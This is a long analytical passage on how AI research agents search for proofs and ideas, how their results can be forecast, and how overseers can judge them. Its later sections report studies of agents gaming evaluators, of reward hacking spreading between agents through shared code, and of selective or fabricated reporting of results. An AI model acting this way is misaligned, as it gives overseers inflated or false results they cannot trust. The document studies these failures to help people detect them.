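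The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips. The conjecture holds that some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many variables there are. If true, it implies that on random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

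PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) briefly reports that instances of a non-public Anthropic model, working inside PSI's own research system, found a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and the system improved the result twice while doing so. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) adds that the system analyzed existing results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate steps.

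That description would fit either kind of search. PSI mentions "instances" of the model without saying how many there were or how many approaches failed. In three days, a few instances could have followed one promising argument, or thousands could have tried different ones. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Scott Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model.

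The proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four experts who studied it told PSI that it extends several lines of research and brings them together in a "rather magical way". This shows that the model's search was guided by specialized literature, from its training or its reading. It does not show whether the model worked out why these ideas would fit together or tried many combinations until one worked.

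A proof of 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one of them right, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so no one could find it by testing whole sequences at random. If a checker could confirm each right step as it came, random choices would need about ten tries per step, or 1,000 in all. The proof checker Lean confirms only that a step is valid, and there are endless valid steps that don't help prove the theorem. Something else has to recognize the ones that do, which takes knowledge of the problem. Lean does let a system try bold or strange arguments at little risk, because it will reject the wrong ones.

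Bisht and colleagues exclude mathematics from their argument against autonomous AI scientists. A proof checker reports within seconds whether a proof is correct, with details of any error, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and give a result that is open to interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find a detector for unusual tables but proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years. The model did far better where the question was exact and a wrong answer was easy to recognize. The comparison is loose, however, because the two projects used different setups. Tang and Yang found that the agents' ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were in all of the 12 fields they studied except mathematics.

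The amount of human help varied. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, telling the model not to give up was all it took to get the cycle double cover proof. Encouragement can make the model try for longer, but it contains no information about the solution, so the direction of the search must have come from the model's training and from what it learned along the way.

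People may have contributed more to the Cohen–Lenstra result. The 1984 conjecture predicts statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in an extended number system. It predicts that, for every odd prime ℓ, one part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, they had been unable to show even that the average was finite before DeepMind's system proved that it is 2, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

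Two systems of cooperating agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, writes that the papers credit Cogentic with generating the arguments, but Pagano's role is unclear. If he suggested which strategy to pursue, much of the direction came from the prompt, as it did when a hint led AlphaEvolve to better Nikodym sets. If he only chose the problem and read drafts, the direction came from the system. DeepMind had not yet released its Lean code, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), but the code wouldn't show where the direction came from, because a formal proof contains only the steps that worked.

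Cogentic doesn't always need such a partner. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Google had posted six papers that the system wrote from bare problem statements with no mathematician involved. One gives the first real improvement since 1992 in the proven speed of randomized methods for factoring large numbers. Another reduces the error of a fast method for finding approximate equilibria in two-player games from above 1/3 to 1/5. These results make it more plausible that the system could supply its own direction for Cohen–Lenstra too.

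Announcements of proofs are about successes, but we could learn a lot about how a system searches from the number of problems it failed to solve. OpenAI's system succeeded 74 percent of the time if it attempted 500 problems to get its 372 results, but less than 1 percent of the time if it attempted 50,000. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture wasn't among the 372. He assumes that OpenAI tried it, in which case at least one failure went unannounced.

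Even a success rate would need to come with the number of attempts per problem. If a system has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each try, at least one of 500 parallel tries will succeed 99 percent of the time. A system with a 60 percent chance per try reaches the same 99 percent with five tries, and the output in either case would be one proof that Lean accepts.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

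Agents usually log a reason for each idea, but the log alone doesn't show whether that reason led to the edit. For example, an agent writes that the network is too shallow to learn complex features, and then makes it deeper. It might have made the network deeper whatever it had written first.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. A reason could therefore have produced an idea only if it appears before the idea. Even then, the model may already have been very likely to propose the idea and have written a reason to suit it. The text alone doesn't show which happened. Stein and Lipton raised the same possibility about scientists.

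The polished papers that accompany AI proofs reveal little about how the systems found the proofs, even when the proofs are correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She found that the paper's citations were "often irrelevant and confusing" and that it relied on a bizarre new construction. Irrelevant references are unlikely to be the source of a proof's ideas. Almost nobody understood any of the 372 proofs when OpenAI released them, although Lean had accepted some of them.

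The gap also affects the figures from Ríos-García and colleagues, in both directions, because their method labels what agents write. If an agent sees a result, says nothing about it, and then picks a test that makes sense only in light of that result, the labels may show ignored evidence even though the agent used it. If an agent writes that a spectrum suggests a certain structure, the labels show an evidence-led hypothesis, even though the model might have named that common structure without seeing the spectrum. Both the 68 percent and the 65 percent may therefore be too high.

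The GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered its hypotheses before running the experiments, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. But a reason registered with a hypothesis may still have played no part in producing it.

To find out whether an agent's reason for an idea affects the idea, an experimenter has to change the reason and see whether the idea changes too. Suppose an agent reads a training log, diagnoses a network that is too shallow, and proposes more layers in 60 of 100 runs. The experimenter could then start 100 runs from the same point but replace the agent's diagnosis with a different one, such as a learning rate that is too high. If the agent still proposes more layers about 60 times, the diagnosis made little or no difference to the proposal. If it does so 10 times and usually proposes lowering the learning rate instead, the diagnosis did affect the proposal.

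One way to test whether an agent's reasons affect the ideas it proposes is to swap one reason for another of the same length, leaving everything else unchanged. The experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues is close to this test but can't replace it, because they inserted actions and results along with the reasoning and measured whether the agent succeeded, not which ideas it proposed. Smith removed reasoning steps from a scaffold, which also changed how much the agent had to read.

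If an agent follows whatever diagnosis it finds in its history, written reasons can steer its proposals, but it may follow a wrong diagnosis as readily as a right one. For the search to be directed, the agent must also write the right diagnosis more often than it would by chance. An experimenter can check that separately by planting a known fault in the training script and counting how often the agent identifies it.

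## Predicting what each kind of search will produce

Researchers may be able to predict what an agent will produce even if they can't tell why it proposed an idea. They may want to predict which ideas will appear, which of them will work, or how fast the best score will rise. Being able to predict one of these may not help much with the others. If a model suggests a deeper network in 40 of every 100 attempts, the suggestion is easy to predict, but its frequency doesn't show whether a deeper network will help.

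### Which ideas will appear

When proposals don't depend on earlier results, the simplest way to predict them is to draw a sample and count how often each idea appears. In the test by Si and colleagues, 51 of Qwen3-30B's 128 ideas were versions of two stock suggestions. If nothing changes, a second batch of 128 should contain about 51 of them again, give or take 8.

A sample can also be used to estimate roughly how likely the next idea is to be of a new kind. A standard method, the Good-Turing estimate, takes this probability to be the share of ideas in the sample that appeared exactly once. If 26 of 128 ideas appeared once, the next idea has about a one in five chance of being new, but the method can't predict what that idea will be.

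We can also predict that the ideas will be made of familiar parts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight AI research tasks and a separate coding agent carry them out. A language model with web access then compared 540 of the final submissions with published work. Most of them tuned a known recipe or combined published components. A few changed a component's structure, and none had a component absent from the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs contained no new component either. The standard was high, since none of the human experts' submissions met it. The prediction also leaves more possibilities open than it seems to, because 1,000 published components form about 500,000 pairs.

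### The best of 15 draws

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest search to forecast, because a sample of independent draws contains most of the necessary information. The 114 draws that Smith collected with the full scaffold's prompt had a mean score of 0.7644 and a standard deviation of 0.0736. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 15 draws lies 1.736 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives

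0.7644 + 1.736 × 0.0736 ≈ 0.892

Smith instead estimated the figure by resampling, which meant picking 15 of the actual scores at random, noting the highest, and repeating this 5,000 times. The highest scores averaged 0.846, only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

The upper tail of the pool is therefore much shorter than a normal curve's. Even if the scores were spread evenly over a range with the same mean and standard deviation, the best of 15 would average 0.876. The highest of the 114 scores was about 0.869, whereas under a normal curve it would be near 0.95. Most likely, many of the programs score just below a ceiling and the poor ones score far lower.

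For example, suppose 80 percent of the programs in a pool score 0.80 and the rest score 0.62. The mean is 0.764 and the standard deviation is 0.072, almost the same as in Smith's pool, and the normal formula predicts 0.889 for the best of 15 draws. But no draw can score above 0.80. The prediction is too high because the low-scoring programs increase the standard deviation without making higher scores possible.

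Resampling avoids this error, but its estimates rest on fewer programs as the number of draws grows. The best of 15 depends mostly on the top fifteenth of the pool, which here is seven or eight programs, and the best of 100 would depend on one or two. Resampling also can't produce a figure above the pool's highest score, 0.869, so predicting the best of 1,000 draws from this pool requires guessing what lies above that score.

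### Rare successes

Suppose one draw in 1,000 produces an excellent program. A pool of 114 draws has only an 11 percent chance of containing one, so such programs will usually seem not to exist. If the pool does contain one, the observed rate is 1 in 114, nearly nine times the true rate.

A small sample can also miss a whole class of proposals. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) explains that when scores come from a mixture of two normal distributions, the one with the larger variance usually produces most of the extreme scores. Suppose 98 percent of proposals are conventional and 2 percent are strange, and both kinds average 0.78, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.10. Fifteen draws have only a 26 percent chance of including a strange proposal. A thousand draws include about 20 strange proposals, the best of which should score about 0.97, while the best of the 980 conventional ones should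 reach only 0.88.

Some methods try to predict the best score from more draws than were sampled. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assumes that the logarithm of the probability of reaching a score falls linearly as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws then adds the same amount to the average best score. If the best of 10 averages 0.80 and the best of 100 averages 0.84, the best of 1,000 should average about 0.88. The method often worked well for predicting rare model behavior from a smaller test. It would predict too high a best score if scores had a ceiling, because each tenfold increase would add less than the one before.

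*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate such a ceiling directly from the tail. The researchers abandoned it because the estimate always equaled the highest score they had seen. Their estimate of the total number of kinds of items was also unstable. It was 337 on one benchmark, but it ranged from 159 to 498 when they left out one sampling run at a time.

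### How fast the best score rises

For independent draws, one forecast requires no knowledge of the scores at all. Each of the first N draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that draw N sets a new record is 1/N, ignoring ties. The expected number of records in N draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Independent draws of constant quality should produce a new best score about 3.3 times on average in 15 draws, counting the first, and 5.2 times in 100. Progress should therefore slow down quickly even if the quality of the draws never changes. All versions of Smith's agent improved less often as their runs went on, and Smith rightly warns that a rising curve of best scores isn't evidence of learning.

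The number of records, or versions that beat the best so far, can be more informative than the shape of the curve. In the search that produced Smith's original motif program, 17 of about 64 tested versions set records, compared with about five expected from independent draws. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, compared with about seven expected. Both searches were evidently building on their earlier successes. A hill climber that makes random edits also builds on its successes, so a high count suggests that a search accumulates gains, but not that the searcher can predict which edits will work.

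### Forecasts from a stated plan

In a directed search, an agent's plan should be a better guide to what it will produce than a count of its past ideas. If a diagnosis determines the next edit, someone who reads that the learning rate is too high can predict that the agent will lower it. If the diagnosis is also correct, they can predict which measurements will improve. A plan may correctly describe the next edit but be wrong about its effect. In an example from Smith, an agent expected a more flexible motif width to raise the score for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score fell by 0.03.

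Five versions of Smith's agent had to predict a range for the overall score, and the result fell inside that range 32 to 61 percent of the time. Most misses were too optimistic, except in the version with a compulsory worksheet, where they were evenly split between too optimistic and too pessimistic. The predictions didn't improve during a run.

The meaning of these percentages depends on how often the agent's ranges were supposed to contain the result. If the target was nine times in ten, the agent was badly overconfident. If it was half the time, the hit rate was about right, but the misses should have fallen equally above and below the ranges. Some optimism is normal in any agent that acts on its most promising forecast, because the highest of several forecasts is the most likely to be too high.

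More accurate predictions also didn't correspond to better results in Smith's experiment. The agent that never reconciled its predictions with the outcomes had the lowest accuracy, with 32 percent of its predictions correct, but it scored well above the full scaffold, which was correct 49 percent of the time.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's expectations shape its proposals. The researchers asked three models for changes to working programs on eight machine-learning tasks. Half the requests were for changes that would improve the score, and half for plausible changes that would worsen it. The model that proposed each change then implemented it. If the models could not predict at all what would work, both kinds of request would have produced improvements equally often.

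| Model | Score improved when asked to improve it | Score improved when asked to worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

All three models could steer the score in the intended direction, though Kimi K3 much less than Fable 5.1. Only 52 percent of Kimi's proposals improved the score when it was trying to improve it, but that was about twice the rate when it was trying to do harm. Each idea was run only once, so some of the smaller changes were due to noise.

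### Forecasting results before the test

For each of 269 edits, Bansal and colleagues then gave five models the task, the current program and the edit, and asked them to predict the new score. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82 percent of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, 69 percent. Always answering "worse" would have been right about 57 percent of the time.

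The models were less accurate at predicting the size of a change. The squared correlation between forecasts and results, R², was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. If forecasts and results both follow a normal curve, picking the idea with the highest forecast captures √R² of the possible gain over an average idea, which is 70 percent for Opus 5.5 and 36 percent for Kimi K3. All five models underestimated large changes, the ones most important for a search to find. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

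The models in this test were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, so it is less likely that Smith's agents were too optimistic simply because the ideas were their own. Smith's agents had to predict the score before writing the code. Bansal's forecasters could see the finished edit, and the three strongest forecasters did worse without it.

In a longer search, even a crude forecast can do fairly well. Jaffe and Sherburn showed models the earlier experiments in a run and had them predict the scores of later ones, for 1,173 predicted experiments in total. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. No forecaster could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives different scores when rerun. The models' average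 error was about halfway between 0.608 and that minimum.

Past results seem to help models forecast experiments more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model ranked experiments it hadn't seen, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Giving the model past results from the same research setup raised its average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, results from other setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.89.

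The records also sped up a simulated search. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster chose three of the available experiments to run. Starting with records from the same setup raised the best final gain by 15.8 percent, and records from other setups raised it by 11.6 percent. Smith's agents had records of their own attempts and didn't improve, perhaps because one run produces few results and most of them concern similar programs.

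In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two published research ideas had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for the majority vote of five experts and 60 percent for the best expert on each topic.

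The gap between the system and the majority vote is only seven pairs, so it could be partly luck. The system's 77 percent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is a much more reliable estimate, but no experts attempted that set. On 33 unpublished ideas paired with baselines, the system was right 21 times (63.6 percent), compared with the 16 or 17 expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues report that models without this training did no better than chance. However, they counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 percent, so GPT-4.1's score of about 52 percent suggests it did better than guessing.

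People may be better than models at judging when their own forecasts are reliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and experts about 20 percent. The experts were right on 80 percent of the questions they considered most predictable and 5 percent of those they considered impossible to predict. The models could not judge their own reliability nearly as well, which an agent must do to decide which experiments it can safely skip.

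### Discarding proposals without testing them

A screener doesn't have to predict exact scores, only to avoid throwing away the best proposals. Xu and colleagues trained theirs, a small language model, on 40,733 tested proposals. During training, it compared proposals from the top 5 percent with the others and received a penalty of

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

for each pair, where sᵢ is its score for the top proposal and sⱼ its score for the other. The penalty is small when the top proposal scores much higher. Nothing in the training rewards the model for ranking mediocre proposals correctly.

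The screener discarded half of 5,783 new proposals and kept 82 percent of the top 5 percent by utility, compared with 50 percent for random discarding. Top proposals make up 8.2 percent of those left to test, up from 5 percent, so finding one takes about 12 tests on average instead of 20. The screener did better than four kinds of prompted judges, including one that compared proposals in a tournament. Showing a judge four similar proposals with their results didn't significantly help. Training the same small model to predict each proposal's rank worked better than many of the prompts but not as well as the screener.

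The new proposals came from the same 12 tasks as the training data, which had about 3,400 tested proposals per task. The result therefore shows that a screener trained on many tested proposals from a task can predict which further proposals will do well on it, but not that the screener would work on a new task, where saving tests matters most.

Other trained forecasters have a similar advantage over prompted ones. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) reports that a trained critic picked the better of two machine-learning programs 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose models. The critic's accuracy fell to 71.5 percent when neither program had appeared in its training.

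A weak forecaster can make an agent's results worse. In the same study, a selector that picked the better program in 56 percent of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents that used it. An agent that tests both programs can keep the better one, but an agent that trusts this selector discards the better one 44 percent of the time, and the tests it saves have to make up for that loss. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, had more success with a model that was right 61.5 percent of the time. Their agent used forecasts to choose programs, then ran those programs to check them, and it reached good solutions six times as fast.

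### What makes a forecast fail

A sample of proposals represents only the model and prompt that produced it, so a forecast based on it may fail when the model changes. When Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B further, its two stock suggestions became more than twice as common, and a forecast of their frequency from the original sample would have been far too low. A screener trained on the old model's proposals may also misjudge the new model's. One remedy, described in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), is to keep testing a few of the current model's top-rated proposals and add the results to the forecaster's records.

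**A changed search space.** Sampling from one version of a problem doesn't show what becomes possible when someone restates it, as Gideoni and colleagues did with the uncertainty principle. Records can mislead for the same reason. In one of Wang and colleagues' setups, the unmodified program already used Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. A statistical forecaster, whose records showed that changes involving Muon had helped elsewhere, predicted a gain of 0.018 for a Muon variant. The variant instead produced a loss of 0.036, close to the 0.035 loss predicted by the language model without records. The language model may have avoided the mistake because it could read the existing program.

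Changing the evaluator does not change the spread of proposals, so anyone who kept the sample can rescore it, but a different proposal may win. Among Smith's independent draws, the one that did best on the held-out benchmark had a middling proxy score of 0.802.

More sampling can also become harmful if the evaluator is imperfect. Yano and Ishibashi (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that wrong answers with a lower average score can still dominate the top scores if their scores vary enough. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, with scores averaging 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The other half are flawed, with scores averaging 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The best of ten draws will usually be sound. With 1,000 draws, the best sound proposal should score about 0.86 and the best flawed one about 0.88. A forecast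 could therefore predict the top score accurately even though the program that earns it is flawed.

**A false premise shared by many proposals.** As calculated earlier, 50 independent proposals with a 2 percent chance each produce at least one success 64 percent of the time. Now suppose all 50 depend on the same premise, which is as likely to be true as false. Each proposal has a 4 percent chance of working if the premise is true and none if it is false. Each proposal's overall chance is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one works falls to 44 percent, and adding more proposals that depend on the premise cannot raise it above 50 percent.

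The two cases also differ in how much failure should lower expectations. If all 50 proposals fail and their chances were independent, another 50 still have a 64 percent chance of producing a success. If the proposals share the premise, the failures reduce the probability that it is true to about 11 percent, and another 50 have only a 10 percent chance. A written plan can help because it may name the premise, which lets someone test it directly.

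A second model's forecast won't necessarily expose a false premise. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, identifying dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose by one standard deviation of the changes seen on that task.

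## Overseeing each kind of search

An overseer deciding whether to trust an agent's result needs different information depending on how the agent found it. Suppose an agent reports that a lower learning rate reduces a model's prediction error. If it chose the lower rate because the training log showed the error jumping up and down, the overseer can check whether the log really shows that, whether a high rate would cause it, and whether the agent would have proposed the change without the log. The agent's account may be wrong on any of these points, and the overseer can sometimes find the fault before anyone runs the full experiment.

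If an agent tried 300 settings and kept the best, the overseer may have no argument to check. The overseer can still examine what the agent was free to change, what the evaluator measures, how the other 299 settings scored, and how the best one scores on a held-out test. Most agents mix directed and undirected search. An agent may reason its way to a new kind of network, then try 50 settings for it and report the best score. The idea can be sound even if that score is mostly luck.

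### Why the winning score is too high

Let a proposal's score be X = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is noise that has nothing to do with quality, both measured from the average proposal. If q and e follow bell curves with variances σ_q² and σ_e², the expected quality of a proposal that scored X is

E[q | X] = X · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

The fraction is the reliability of the score. When the two variances are equal, it is one half, so we should expect half of the winner's lead over the average proposal to be noise.

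With 100 proposals and a standard deviation of 1 for both true quality and scoring error, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's observed lead over the average proposal should therefore be about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, and its true lead about half that, or 1.8. The reported improvement is thus twice the real one, though choosing the top scorer is still sensible because it beats the average proposal by a wide margin.

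| Proposals tested | Winner's observed lead | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

An overseer who sees only the winning attempt can't make this correction. It requires the scores of all the attempts, which give the total variance, and repeated runs of one program, which give the variance of the noise.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result for agents that improve a system step by step, and relates it to a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring inherit. It also shows that a keep-or-discard rule makes the bias worse when most edits are harmful. If an edit truly lowers the score by 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the loop keeps the edit only 16 percent of the time, but when it does, the edit appears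 to raise the score by about half a point on average.

Reliability tends to fall late in a search, when an agent is testing small variations on one good program. If the standard deviation of true quality shrinks to 0.5 while the noise stays at 1, reliability drops to 0.2. The best of 100 variants then scores 2.8 above the average, but only about 0.6 of that is real. Directed search usually needs fewer tests, so its best score is less inflated, but its scores are no more reliable if all its proposals are about equally good.

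The formula assumes that the noise is independent of the search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how an agent can break that assumption by repeatedly requesting scores on the same validation data and adjusting its model to those particular examples. The paper assumes that the gap between validation and true performance is usually small in machine-learning research, and tries to explain why.

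The gap isn't always small. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on the MLE-bench competitions in which choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure somewhat overstates the harm of choosing by validation score, because the test score also decides the medals and choosing by it takes advantage of luck on the test. Besides overfitting, *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to bugs that inflate validation scores and agents that report their own scores dishonestly.

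### Programs that do well only on the proxy

Testing more candidates can even make the chosen program worse. Smith took batches of different sizes from the independent draws in the motif-finding experiment, selected the program with the highest proxy score in each batch, and looked up its score on the held-out benchmark. As the batches grew, the selected program's held-out score fell in one pool but rose and leveled off in the other.

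The difference comes from a single program in the first pool, which had the highest proxy score of all 114 draws but did very badly on the benchmark. A batch of 15 has a 13 percent chance of including it, and a batch of 100 has an 88 percent chance. One example isn't enough to estimate how common the problem is, but it shows that selection alone can cause it, even when no agent has refined anything against the proxy.

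Prolonged refinement lowered scores on the held-out benchmark. In one of Smith's runs, an early program scored 0.816, a later one 0.844, and one from the heavily optimized final stage 0.699. Smith also ran three evolutionary systems on the task. Their programs from the middle of a run scored about 0.85 to 0.86. The final programs had nearly perfect proxy scores but scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark or found no motifs in real data. The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from an evolutionary run whose proxy score peaked at only 0.836.

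These results support saving programs throughout a run instead of saving only the last one. However, Smith could tell which stage was best only by looking at the held-out scores. Anyone who uses a benchmark to decide when to stop needs a different one for the final test.

Zou and colleagues track the problem with a signed gap, the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data. If validation improves by 0.20 and the test by 0.05, the gap is 0.15, which suggests that the agent has fitted its program to the validation feedback. A negative gap means the test data are harder.

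Repeating the same test helps catch lucky results but not this kind of overfitting. A program that scored well by luck will usually score lower on a second run, but one that fits the quirks of 15 datasets will get the same high score every time until someone tests it on different data.

### Exploiting the evaluator

Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision shows how hard it is to design an evaluator that agents can't exploit. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers on a separate server and removed obvious giveaways from the data, but the agents still found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some methods relied on accidental patterns in the data, and others used the scoring server's feedback to learn about the test. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

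Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and did the same things.

Both kinds of search can produce exploits. Undirected search keeps whatever scores well, so it can find a flaw in the evaluator without anything in the system recognizing it as one. In directed search, an agent that reasons about its problem can also reason about how the scoring works. Several of the exploits in Anthropic's study took more than one deliberate step, so evidence that a search is directed is no reason to check the evaluator less carefully.

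Wen and colleagues included test data from sources other than the training data, a common safeguard. This failed on the math and coding tasks because the accidental patterns were also present in the new sources. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely different datasets, and they tested two methods that the agents had developed on chat data this way. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method worked on both math and code. The other worked on math but failed on code, where it relied on predictions that the strong model was bad at making.

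Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78 percent of the performance gap in the original experiment, but in production it improved the result by only half a point, within the noise. They suspect they set it up poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgments. They may be right, but until someone makes the method work at that scale, its original score is evidence only about two small models and one kind of data.

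Even a genuine improvement may come with damage that nobody measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in models. The researchers checked for side effects only in math, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and acknowledge that the methods may have harmed other abilities.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

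Agents that build on one another's work can copy one another's exploits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated. The 17 experiments included about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

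When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled test, Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record and changed nothing else, which raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent.

The 44 percent is high because the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated when they didn't see it. Research agents nearly always know what their evaluator rewards, so they may not need an example to copy.

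Cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code in the record cheated anyway. The next agent can still learn from a rejected program how to pass the test. This is a problem for any system that puts earlier attempts, including failed ones, into later prompts. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected code would help.

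Timing mattered too. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labeled as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, usually with a cheat already planted.

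It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's good behavior in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

Independent draws prevent agents from copying a cheat, but also from building on one another's good ideas. Replacing the agent between tasks may protect against cheating with fewer drawbacks. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent.

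### Selective reporting

An agent can mislead people without cheating on any task by reporting only the attempts that came out well. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research systems for this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave each system five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the order of the test results.

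The second version of The AI Scientist never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results when given the original results, but it did so in 49 percent of 200 trials after the reversal. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 percent to 10 percent. Both systems were using the test data to decide what to report, so the test could no longer measure how good the reported result was. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of what they had received, and they didn't always mention this in the paper.

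These systems used older models, but newer agents also select favorable results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test would report a significant result 5 percent of the time. The agents' rates ranged from 54 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 98 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 88 percent. A person would have to run 15 independent tests on such data to have a 54 percent chance of at least one significant result, and about 76 to have a 98 percent chance.

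The request for a compelling finding surely encouraged this behavior. Some agents corrected their results for the number of analyses, but that wasn't enough, because they had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

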